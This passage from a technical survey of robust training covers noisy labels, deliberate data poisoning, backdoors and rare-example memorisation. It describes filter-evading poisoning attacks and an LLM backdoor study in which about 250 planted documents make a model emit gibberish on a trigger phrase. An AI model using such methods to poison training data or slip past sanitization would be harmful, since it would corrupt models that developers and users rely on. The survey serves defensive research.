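This loss, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct preferences, because the contributions of the wrong ones cancel. The formula requires the flip rate $\varepsilon$ to be below one half, since preference labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

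Under ordinary DPO, a badly fitted pair with $h=-5$ affects the gradient about 150 times as strongly as a well-fitted pair with $h=5$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the robust loss reduces that ratio to about 4, mostly by strengthening the effect of the well-fitted pair, and it does not weaken the effect of the badly fitted one. The unhinged loss is similar in this respect, and neither loss has a lower limit.

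Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on generating positive film reviews and on a public set of dialogues that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. They report that it withstood wrong preferences better than ordinary DPO and some simpler fixes. The cancellation depends on every pair having the same flip rate, but in practice people are more likely to disagree about two responses of similar quality than about a good one and a terrible one.

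### Image generators trained by flow matching

Flow matching trains an image generator to turn random noise into images step by step. Each training step draws a straight line from a random starting point $x_0$ to a real image $x_1$. At time $t$, between 0 and 1, the position on the line is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$. The network receives the position, the time and the image's class label, and learns to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$. Training minimises the squared prediction error, so bad examples can dominate training much as they dominate a mean.

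Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour (2026), in *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise*, show that a damaged image and a wrong label disturb this process differently. If damage changes the image by $\Delta$, the position changes by $t\Delta$ and the correct velocity appears to change by $\Delta$. Write $v$ for the network's prediction and $r$ for its error on the undamaged image. The error on the damaged one is

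$$r + \big[v(x_t+t\Delta)-v(x_t)\big]-\Delta$$

The change in position is zero at the start of the path and grows towards the end. In the experiments, clean and damaged images were easier to tell apart at intermediate and late times.

The method for damaged images keeps a running average of each image's squared error and samples late times more often. After a warm-up in which all images have full weight, it reduces the weight of images with high averages, with a smooth transition around a percentile the user chooses. An image exactly at that percentile, such as the 80th, has a weight of one half. The method can still reduce the weight of rare but valid images because they are hard to fit, and it can fail to do so for damaged images that are easy to fit.

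In a mislabelled example, the image and its path are correct and only the class given to the network is wrong, which allows a more specific check than the size of the error. The method computes the network's error on the same path under the recorded label and under the other labels, and reduces the example's weight if another label gives a clearly smaller error. A difficult but correctly labelled image should have a large error under every label, so it is more likely to keep its weight than under a rule based on loss alone.

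Trying every label takes a lot of compute, so the training code does it only at scheduled intervals and keeps the weights fixed in between. Kurucu and colleagues tested both methods on two-dimensional toy data and CIFAR-10, and also tested the label method on CIFAR-100 and WebVision. They report better results than standard flow matching and robust training methods adapted from classification. Both methods assume that bad examples are a minority the network can distinguish from the rest.

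## Experiments with deliberate poisoning

Poisoning experiments use examples chosen to do harm instead of random mistakes. The experimenter computes these examples with an algorithm, adds them to the training data, and tests whether training with a defence still produces a usable model. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker planned for a defence.

### Trimmed regression under attack

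Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tested a trimmed loss on linear regression. Their defence, TRIM, alternates between fitting the model and selecting records, as in the trimmed training described earlier. It starts from a random subset of the data and keeps exactly as many records as the dataset held before the attack.

The three datasets covered doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on personal loans, and house prices. Planted records made up 4% to 20% of the training set. The attacker wanted to make predictions worse overall, knew the training data and the learning method, and could choose the inputs and target value of each planted record within the range of the real data. With 20% planted data and no defence, the warfarin dose predicted by LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, changed by at least 139%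 for half the patients.

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with three older methods. For Huber regression, they tried five thresholds and used the best. RANSAC fits a model to a random sample and starts again with another sample if too many records lie far from the fit. RONI, which Nelson and colleagues had proposed for spam filters, drops records that make the model perform worse on a small validation sample.

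The table shows the squared error when ridge regression, another penalised form of regression, predicts house prices, as a multiple of the error without an attack. The Huber and RONI figures are calculated from ratios that Jagielski and colleagues report.

| Training | Error relative to the clean model |
|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 60 |
| Attack, Huber | 198 |
| Attack, RONI | 71 |
| Attack, RANSAC | 4.7 |
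| Attack, TRIM | At most 1.01 |

TRIM's error was at most 1% higher than the clean model's on all three datasets, under both ridge regression and LASSO. It was also the fastest defence, taking about 0.02 seconds on the house price dataset.

Jagielski and colleagues say the older methods failed because the planted records resemble the real ones. This can only be part of the explanation, because TRIM found the planted records by their residuals, so they must still lie far from the correct fit. Huber regression also has no protection against influential inputs, and this attacker chose the inputs as well as the target values.

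A short argument bounds the damage that planted data can do to a trimmed fit. Suppose there are $n$ clean records and $\alpha n$ planted ones, and the defender keeps $n$ records. Let $L^*$ be the average loss of ordinary regression on the clean data alone. The defender could keep all the clean records and use that clean model, for a total loss of $nL^*$, so the best trimmed fit has a total loss no higher than this. At least $(1-\alpha)n$ of the records it keeps are clean. Losses are never negative, so the average loss on those clean records is at most

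$$\frac{nL^*}{(1-\alpha)n} = \frac{L^*}{1-\alpha}$$

With 1,000 clean records and 200 planted ones, the limit is 1.25 times the clean loss. This holds whatever the attacker plants, but it covers only the clean records that the fit keeps, so up to 200 others could fit very badly. The limit is also guaranteed only for the best possible trimmed fit, which TRIM may not find.

The experiments favoured TRIM in two ways. TRIM received the exact number of planted records, and the attack was designed to damage undefended regression, not to evade trimming.

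### Guessing how much is planted

In practice, a defender does not know the contamination fraction, which may be zero. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested the effect of guessing it wrong. They planted 4% bad data in the same three datasets and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error rose when the guess was too low, because planted records stayed in the training set, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful genuine records.

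The usual way to tune such a setting is to see which value works best on validation data. That doesn't work here, because the validation data come from the same poisoned collection. Müller and colleagues instead look at the training loss. Their method, iTrim, works as follows:

1. Choose a range of possible contamination fractions, including zero.
2. Run TRIM with each one and record the training loss on the records it keeps.
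3. Move up through the fractions until the loss almost stops falling.
4. Use that fraction for the final run.

The five measurements from earlier (9, 10, 10, 11 and 60) show why this can work. Removing one reading lowers the mean squared residual from about 400 to 0.5, and removing a second lowers it only to 0.22. The sharp bend after one removal shows that there is one bad reading.

As written, the rule selects the first fraction at which the *latest* increase made little difference, which is one step beyond the bend. In this example, it would drop a good reading along with the 60. When the steps are small, the extra step discards little good data.

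Müller and colleagues tested iTrim on 26 datasets with seven regression methods, including a neural network. Planted records made up 0% to 10% of the data. The attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a separate sample of similar data, but planting 4% still doubled the squared error of most methods. They ran TRIM with a fixed guess that 14% of the data was planted, while iTrim searched for the fraction, up to a limit of 14%. Both defences reduced the damage, but iTrim did better throughout, especially when the true fraction was far below 14%.

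One experiment used the warfarin data, which came from 59 contributors. Müller and colleagues planted 2% poisoned data, slightly more than an average contributor's share. The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted dose.

| Regression method | Clean data | 2% planted | 2% planted, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
| Huber | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
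| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| Support vector | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |

For the median method, the attack left 21% fewer patients with a predicted dose within 20% of the correct one. With iTrim, the median reduction was zero.

Huber regression needed almost no extra defence here, although it had made the results much worse in the house-price experiment. This is probably because these planted records had realistic inputs and wrong target values, so limiting the influence of large residuals was enough. The same loss can work very well or not at all, depending on which part of a record the attacker controls.

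The bend that iTrim detects exists because the planted records had very large losses. An attacker who planted more moderate errors would produce a smoother curve, making the bend much harder for iTrim to detect.

### Planted examples that pass for normal

An attacker who expects data sanitization can choose examples that the filter will keep. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested this on classifiers that separate two classes with a linear boundary. They ran five automatic filters, one at a time, which removed examples according to:

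- distance from the centre of their class
- distance from that centre along the line joining the two classes
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from a low-dimensional approximation of the data
- distance from their fifth-nearest neighbour

Each filter removed 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poisoned points equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and tried to get past all five filters at once. An attack counted as successful only if it substantially raised the error under every filter.

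On the Enron spam dataset, the attacks raised test error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, which are classified as positive or negative, they raised it from 12% to 29%. The Enron training set has 4,137 messages, so poisoning at 3% means about 124 planted messages. The filters discarded more than 200 messages, enough to remove every planted one if those had ranked as the most suspicious.

Many of these filters compare each example with the rest of the data, which includes the other planted examples. A planted example far from all genuine data looks isolated if it is alone, but not if several others lie close to it. Loss can also fail to reveal a group of planted examples, because fitting many similar odd examples lowers the training loss much more than fitting one. Once the model fits the group, each member has a low loss.

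The main weakness of trimmed losses against an attacker is that they rely on harmful examples fitting badly, but the model used to rank the examples may already have learned the harmful ones. A coordinated group of records can have the same effect as the single influential record in the earlier regression example, without any of them looking extreme.

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters. One of their new attacks raised the error on Enron above 20%, but a more basic version, much like earlier attacks, never raised it above 10%. Testing the filters only against older attacks would have made them look much safer than they were.

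The damage also varied a lot between datasets. With 3% planted data, the new attack raised the error from about 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish, but had almost no effect on handwritten 1s and 7s. The earlier certificates for these two image datasets had ruled out large increases at such low contamination when the defender uses both distance filters.

Increasing regularization, a penalty on large parameters, can make a model more vulnerable to poisoning, even though the penalty limits how far any one example can move the model. A heavily penalised model is less able to fit both the few planted examples and the rest of the data.

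The experiments deliberately favoured the attacker by giving access to the test set and all the clean training data, and few real attackers would have either. The filters were also entirely automatic, whereas a person might notice a planted email at once, because it is a set of word counts that may not correspond to any sensible message.

### When a defence does worse than none

An attacker can get past defences without knowing which one is in use. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) had their attacker try to increase the model's error while keeping planted records close to the pattern of the clean data. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance between these aims. At 1 the attacker tries only to increase the error, and at 0.1 it mostly tries to stay hidden.

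This attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Planted data made up between 0% and 45% of the training set. Such high shares are unusual in poisoning research, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that they are realistic for sensor data. Many sensors come from the same few suppliers, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise many with little extra effort.

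They tested linear regression on four datasets, which cover loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. They also tested small neural networks on the first two. For each defence they report a gain, which is the percentage by which it reduced the test error compared with no defence. A defence that raises the error from 0.10 to 0.15 has a gain of −50%.

Most of the tested defences, including TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER (the gradient filter discussed earlier), had negative gains against the stealthiest attacks. Huber regression did poorly at every level of stealth on all datasets except appliances. Even against attackers who made no effort to hide, some defences helped only when the share of planted data was low, for example below 15%.

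The experimental settings explain some of these losses. TRIM and SEVER had to reject 40% of the records whatever the true contamination, because the tests went up to 45%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are planted and a defence rejects 400. If it catches every planted record, it still discards 300 genuine ones. If it catches none, the planted share rises from 10% to 16.7%. The defences might have done less harm with a better estimate of the contamination, so the results overstate how badly they would do if configured carefully.

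TRIM can fail even when the estimate of the number of planted records is right. In an artificial example with one input, it was given the exact number but began to keep some of these records once they exceeded about 24% of the data. By then the planted records had probably pulled the fitted line so close to them that many genuine records had larger errors than they did.

Without a defence, test error was lower the more weight the attacker put on staying hidden, so a negative gain also does not mean that the stealthy attacks did the most damage. Stealthy records each do less damage but survive filtering, and the attacker can make up part of the difference by planting more of them.

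Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each record a predicted value $\mu$ and a variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + x^\top \Sigma x$$

The first term is the estimated noise in the data, and the second is the model's uncertainty about its coefficients at input $x$. BayesClean rejects records that lie too far from $\mu$ in units of $\sigma$. It therefore needs neither a guess at the contamination fraction nor trusted records. Planted records that fit badly also increase the noise estimate, which widens the accepted band and makes BayesClean less likely to reject genuine records when the fit has shifted.

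With linear regression, BayesClean was competitive at low contamination and outperformed most other defences once planted records exceeded about 20% to 30% of the data, including against stealthy attacks. In the artificial example, it still filtered out planted records at 30% contamination. Its gains were steadier as contamination rose, whereas TRIM and SEVER tended to do well at low contamination and then deteriorate.

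BayesClean does less for neural networks. It can screen the data with its linear model before a network trains on them, and it was competitive in most of those tests. But negative gains were common, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that networks are harder to defend. DUTI, which checks the training data against a small trusted set, also did well with linear regression, except on the Boston house prices. A few records known to be clean may therefore help as much as a more sophisticated statistical rule.

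Part of BayesClean's advantage may come from using a narrower band than the attack allowed for. The experiments rejected every record outside an inner band of half a standard deviation, while the attack's stealth term favours records about one standard deviation from the clean fit. If errors are normal and the band is symmetric, it contains only about 38% of clean records. The share in practice may differ, because the published pseudocode compares the size of the target value with the size of $\mu + 0.5\sigma$ rather than measuring the distance between target and prediction. An attacker who knew about BayesClean could aim inside the band, but the experiments do not include such an attacker.

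### Backdoors that the model learns quickly

Methods that discount high losses are particularly poorly suited to defending against backdoor poisoning. A typical backdoor always pairs one simple pattern with one label. This is easier to learn than the features that identify a cat, so a network often fits the planted examples within the first few passes through the data. After that, they have lower losses than many genuine examples.

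A robust loss then gives the planted examples nearly full weight. Under generalized cross-entropy with $q=0.7$, an example with $p=0.99$ has a weight of 0.99, while a difficult genuine example with $p=0.3$ has a weight of 0.43. Trimming can even increase the proportion of planted examples. If 1,000 of 50,000 examples carry a trigger and a trimmed loss drops 10,000 difficult genuine ones, that proportion rises from 2% to 2.5%.

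*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) turns this around by treating a suspiciously low loss as the warning sign. Training in the first stage uses the modified loss

$$\operatorname{sign}(f-\gamma)\, f$$

where $f$ is an example's cross-entropy and $\gamma$ is a threshold, such as 0.5. Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it the sign changes, and training pushes the loss back up. Most genuine examples therefore stay near the threshold, while the network learns many of the planted ones so readily that their losses fall well below it.

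The method then sets aside the roughly 1% of examples with the lowest losses. After more ordinary training, it deliberately raises the loss on these examples, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. It does not have to find every planted example, because they share a trigger and unlearning some of them weakens the whole backdoor. In tests with ten attacks, the method greatly reduced the success rate of most, even when planted examples made up 10% of the data.

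The method depends on the backdoor being easier to learn than the real task. Li, Lyu and colleagues found that networks learned stronger attacks faster, so a weak or subtle backdoor may not stand out. Some genuine examples are also very easy to learn, so an unusually low loss doesn't prove tampering, just as an unusually high loss doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

A large dataset from the web could also contain several backdoors from unrelated attackers. In *Protecting against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of backdoor in the same training set. The models learned multiple backdoors with little loss of accuracy on clean data. Existing defences, mostly tested against one attack at a time, often failed. A plausible reason is that a defence that removes a fixed number of suspicious examples can use up that number on the most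 conspicuous attack and leave the others in place.

The paper's own defence, BaDLoss, records how each example's loss changes during training. It compares these curves with those from a small set of examples known to be clean, removes the examples whose curves look abnormal, and retrains the model. It can flag examples that the model learns either unusually fast or unusually slowly, unlike a rule that looks only for high losses or only for low ones.

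With several simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was about 8% with BaDLoss and 64% with the other defences. On a dataset of German traffic signs, the figures were about 10% and 84%. BaDLoss needs trusted examples, and an attacker who knew about it might look for planted examples with ordinary loss curves.

### A small, nearly constant number of documents

For large language models, the contamination fraction may be the wrong quantity to watch. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Some documents planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever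 a trigger phrase appeared.

About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack. For the largest model, the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Smaller experiments on fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model on further examples, also suggested that the number of planted examples matters more than their share.

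This makes it hard to set a defence based on a fixed fraction of the data. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which the planted documents supplied roughly 420,000. A defender who dropped the most suspicious 0.1% would discard about 600 times as much text as the attacker had planted, and would still miss the attack if the planted documents ranked as ordinary. An attacker needs no more documents when the dataset grows, so an allowance that rises with the size of the data increasingly exceeds what the attack requires.

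The experiment does not show that the planted documents were hard to detect. Random text is unpredictable, so a filter for high-loss documents might well have caught many of them. A backdoor that produced fluent text would be harder for such a filter to detect. Research from 2026 also found that some poison survives filtering of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for much larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

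## What discounting costs in accuracy and on rare examples

A robust objective discounts poorly fitted examples even when the data contain no errors, and some of those examples are useful. For a simple average of normally distributed data, the cost is a known loss of precision. For data with many rare cases, it can be a whole kind of input that the model never learns. (Adversarial training, a defence against evasion, has a separate accuracy cost.)

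### The price on normal data

Statisticians measure this loss of accuracy using efficiency, which is also used to set the usual Huber threshold. *Robust Geodesic Regression* (2020) defines efficiency in large samples as the variance of the sample mean divided by the variance of the robust estimate. For normal data, the median's efficiency is $2/\pi$, or about 64%. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of records, so the median needs about 157 records to be as precise as the mean of 100.

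*Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020) points out that the Huber loss gives least squares when its threshold is very large and median regression when the threshold is near zero. Intermediate thresholds fall between the two. The figures below come from standard large-sample formulas for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Estimate | Efficiency | Records needed to match the mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|
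| Huber, $k=2$ | 99% | 101 |
| Huber, $k=1.345$ | 95% | 105 |
| Huber, $k=0.5$ | 79% | 126 |
| Median | 64% | 157 |
| Trimmed squared loss, dropping 5% | 72% | 139 |
| Trimmed squared loss, dropping 20% | 35% | 286 |

Trimming 5% of clean records reduces precision by far more than 5%, because the fit itself determines which records are dropped. If the estimate is slightly too high, the cutoff removes more of the low records and fewer of the high ones, so the remaining records reinforce the error. The Huber loss avoids this because records beyond the threshold stay in the fit, with their influence held at the cap.

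These reductions in accuracy depend on the errors being normally distributed. If the errors follow the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the median matches the mean's accuracy with only half as many records.

No comparable formula exists for neural networks. In the experiments on mislabelled data, α-MAE did best on CIFAR-100 with 40% uniform noise but scored 3.3 points below cross-entropy on clean labels. Some of that gap may come from the underfitting that affects such losses on hard datasets, and some may come from the loss discounting correct examples that the model needed.

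### Why some rare examples have to be memorised

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate model on many natural datasets has to memorise some odd examples, including some that turn out to be useless. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, viewpoint and background. The mixture is long-tailed, meaning that a few subpopulations are common and many are rare.

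A training set of $n$ examples will contain only one example from some subpopulations. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all inputs, the model will probably receive similar inputs again, so memorising the example's label improves its accuracy. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to tell which case applies, so a learner that avoids memorising all such examples also loses the accuracy it would have gained from the useful ones.

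Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the model's expected error:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons misfitted}$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a^2(1-a)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a(1-a)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $a$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance of drawing it exactly once is proportional to $a(1-a)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once in the data.

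His numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies, so the frequency of the $i$-th most common one is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. A learner that guesses the singletons' labels among ten classes gets nine in ten wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points of error ($0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47$). This increase is large compared with the best possible learner's error of about 15%.

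The argument applies even to some wrong labels. If an example is the only member of its subpopulation, its recorded label is usually still the best guess available, and the learner should fit it. But the learner can infer the correct label from other members when there are many of them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. A robust loss is therefore safest for subpopulations with many examples.

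Feldman's basic model assumes that a learner can predict little about many subpopulations until it has seen a member of each. But real images share features across subpopulations, which should make singletons less important. Li and colleagues also note that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets, and that memorising errors may hurt when the noise rate is high. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples has a further benefit, because a model can combine what it learned from them.

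### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. To estimate memorisation, they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given example with those that were not. Measuring it directly would mean retraining without each example in turn, which would take millions of runs. They also used the same networks to estimate how much each training image helps with each test image.

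On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, although they included mislabelled and highly ambiguous ones.

In a more selective test on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image greatly improved accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on a single training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images, accuracy fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

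This figure is probably too high, for two reasons. Feldman and Zhang chose the training images for their effect on the same test images they used to measure the drop. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, which benefit most from memorisation, though over 80% of the influences were below the level where near-duplicates dominate.

Neither experiment used a robust loss. Removal is the extreme case of discounting, and a loss that only reduces an example's weight may still let the network learn it eventually.

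Differentially private training also limits how much any one record can affect the model, to protect personal data. Feldman cites results by Papernot and colleagues in which private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The same models reached 99.2% and 92.8% without privacy. Private training also adds random noise, so limited memorisation may not explain the whole gap. The smaller drop in accuracy on MNIST fits the theory, since handwritten digits vary less and Feldman and Zhang found only 35 high-influence pairs there.

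### A trimmed dataset of 1,000 examples

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, of which 30 have wrong labels and 20 are rare but correct. If these 50 have the highest losses, a trimmed loss that drops the highest 5% removes all 20 rare examples along with the 30 errors.

A more accurate estimate of the contamination doesn't solve the problem. If loss cannot separate 30 mislabelled examples from 20 rare ones, a defender who knows that exactly 30 labels are wrong and drops 30 examples will remove, on average, 18 mislabelled examples and 12 rare ones. That leaves 12 mislabelled examples and 8 rare ones.

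Average accuracy can hide the harm to rare inputs. Suppose the rare kinds make up 2% of future inputs, and ordinary training gets 90% of the common inputs and 80% of the rare ones right. If dropping all 50 examples raises accuracy on common inputs to 93%, because this removes the errors, and lowers it on rare inputs to 10%, average accuracy still rises from 89.8% to 91.3%, so anyone who compares only the averages will conclude that trimming worked.

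### Training for the worst-off group

Group-robust training aims to prevent this outcome. Its usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across a set of groups, such as demographic groups or combinations of object and background. When group labels are unavailable during training, a common approach is distributionally robust optimisation, which gives high-loss examples more weight.

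One version minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss on the worst-fitted share $\alpha$ of the data. No group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data can have an average loss higher than the CVaR, so a low CVaR protects every such group, known or unknown. In the case of 1,000 examples, CVaR with $\alpha = 5\%$ trains on only the 50 worst-fitted, 30 of which have wrong labels.

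Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found this problem on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Distributionally robust training did worse than ordinary training even on the worst-off group, and its accuracy jumped from epoch to epoch. When they removed the 1,000 worst-fitted of the 5,049 training examples, the method became accurate and stable. That test alone proves little, because they also removed difficult genuine cases. But when they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, ordinary training got slightly worse and distributionally robust training got much worse.

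DORO was an early attempt to resist outliers and protect unknown groups at once. In the CVaR version, each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch and sort the losses.
2. Ignore the highest share $\varepsilon$ as probable outliers.
3. Average the losses of the worst-fitted share $\alpha$ of the rest.
4. Adjust the model to lower that average.

With $\varepsilon=3\%$ and $\alpha=5\%$, the method would skip 30 of the 1,000 examples and train on the next 48 or so. If the mislabelled examples have the highest losses, those 48 include all 20 rare examples and no errors. If mislabelled and rare examples can't be told apart by their losses, the 48 include about 12 errors and 8 rare examples. That is still much better than CVaR alone, which trains on 50 examples, 30 of them errors.

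The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the CivilComments task is to classify online comments as toxic or not. The $\chi^2$ version gradually increases the weight of examples as their loss rises, instead of selecting a fixed share of examples.

| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
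| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| $\chi^2$ | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| $\chi^2$ with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Adding DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, though the 0.6-point gain for $\chi^2$ on CelebA is well within the margin of error. Average accuracy for $\chi^2$ on CelebA fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, although Zhai and colleagues write that average accuracy improved consistently. Both figures are far below the 95.0% of ordinary training because $\chi^2$ training concentrates on the worst-fitted examples.

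Choosing $\varepsilon$ well is difficult. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose as $\varepsilon$ increased to 0.5% and then fell. The smallest group is only about 0.8% of the dataset, so raising $\varepsilon$ to that level could in principle discard the whole group. Zhai and colleagues used group labels on the validation data to choose the final settings, and they found none of the methods they tried for selecting a model without those labels satisfactory.

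They also proved that, if the losses have a bounded second moment, the exact minimiser of the CVaR version has a CVaR on clean data within order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that the practical algorithm is not guaranteed to find that minimiser, and that its filtering rule can fail even on a simple problem like estimating a mean.

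### Weights from a trusted reference set

A newer approach does not use the loss as a signal. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses models that learn shortcuts. Its main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. Only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 show waterbirds on land.

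Mislabelled examples quickly outnumber such a small group. If 10% of the labels flip at random, about 350 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird", seven times the number of correctly labelled waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the background fits both groups badly.

The new method, POTER, compares each training image with a small set of trusted ones. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, where the cost here is squared distance between image features. POTER works as follows:

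1. Build a reference set from validation images with known groups, giving the minority groups a larger share than they have in training.
2. Convert all the images to features with a network already trained on ImageNet.
3. Within each labelled class, find the cheapest way to turn the training distribution into the reference distribution.
4. For each training image $i$, calculate how much the total cost would change if that image counted for more. Call this $h_i$.
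5. Give the image a weight proportional to $\exp(-h_i/\tau)$, equalise the total weight of the classes, cap the largest weights and train normally.

The weight formula has the same form as Birrell and Ebrahimi's, with $h_i$ in place of the loss. A landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird looks unlike the trusted waterbirds, so it gets a low weight, while a real waterbird on land gets a high one. In the version without added noise, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land.

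Weighting training images by their distance to the nearest trusted images works much less well than POTER, with a worst-group accuracy of 76.7% against 90.9%. Many training images can lie close to the same few trusted ones, and a distance rule gives them all high weights. Optimal transport instead divides a limited amount of reference weight among them.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, at different rates of uniform label noise. Ordinary training reaches 62.6% without added noise.

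| Method | How it finds examples to emphasise | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Known groups with high loss | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| JTT | Errors of a first model | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| AFR | Poor fit under a first model | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | Corrects labels by neighbours' votes, then retrains | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| END | Uncertainty of a first model | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |
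| POTER | Similarity to trusted examples | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

JTT's collapse shows that emphasising the examples a model gets wrong can fail badly when labels are noisy. END is almost unaffected by noise but loses about 8 points when no noise is added. Jo and colleagues copied the JTT and END results from an earlier paper, so those two rows are less comparable with the rest.

POTER's advantage is smaller elsewhere. At 30% noise on CelebA, it scores 78.2%, barely above END's 77.8%. On CivilComments at the same rate, POTER, AFR and KNN-RAD all score about 63%, within a point of one another.

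Label errors are harder to handle when they are concentrated in the minority groups. When 60% of the labels in the two small Waterbirds groups were wrong, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell to 7.5%, because wrong labels outnumbered right ones among neighbours. POTER still reached 78.3%, but its reference set contained only minority images in this test and a balanced mix of groups in the uniform-noise test. A practitioner who does not know which kind of noise is present would have to guess which reference set to use.

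### Ways to keep the rare examples

A warm-up period gives the network time to learn small groups before the discounting starts. If the 20 rare examples in the dataset of 1,000 all belong to one group, the network can use what it learns from each to fit the others, and their losses may fall before the losses on the mislabelled examples do. The network can't do this if each rare example belongs to a different group. A long warm-up also lets the network memorise wrong labels, a risk that Birrell and Ebrahimi call the warm-up obstacle.

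If the groups are known, the defender can trim each one separately. Suppose the 20 rare examples form one group and all 30 errors lie among the other 980 examples. Dropping the worst-fitted 5% of each group removes one rare example and 49 others, which can include all 30 errors. But if 12 of the 20 rare examples had wrong labels, the same rule would remove at most one of those errors. An attacker who targets a small subpopulation would also benefit, because the rule removes few examples from a small group.

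A small trusted set provides information that the loss does not. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, useful rare examples differ from useless ones in that they strongly improve the prediction on some other example. Checking for that benefit requires other examples with reliable labels.

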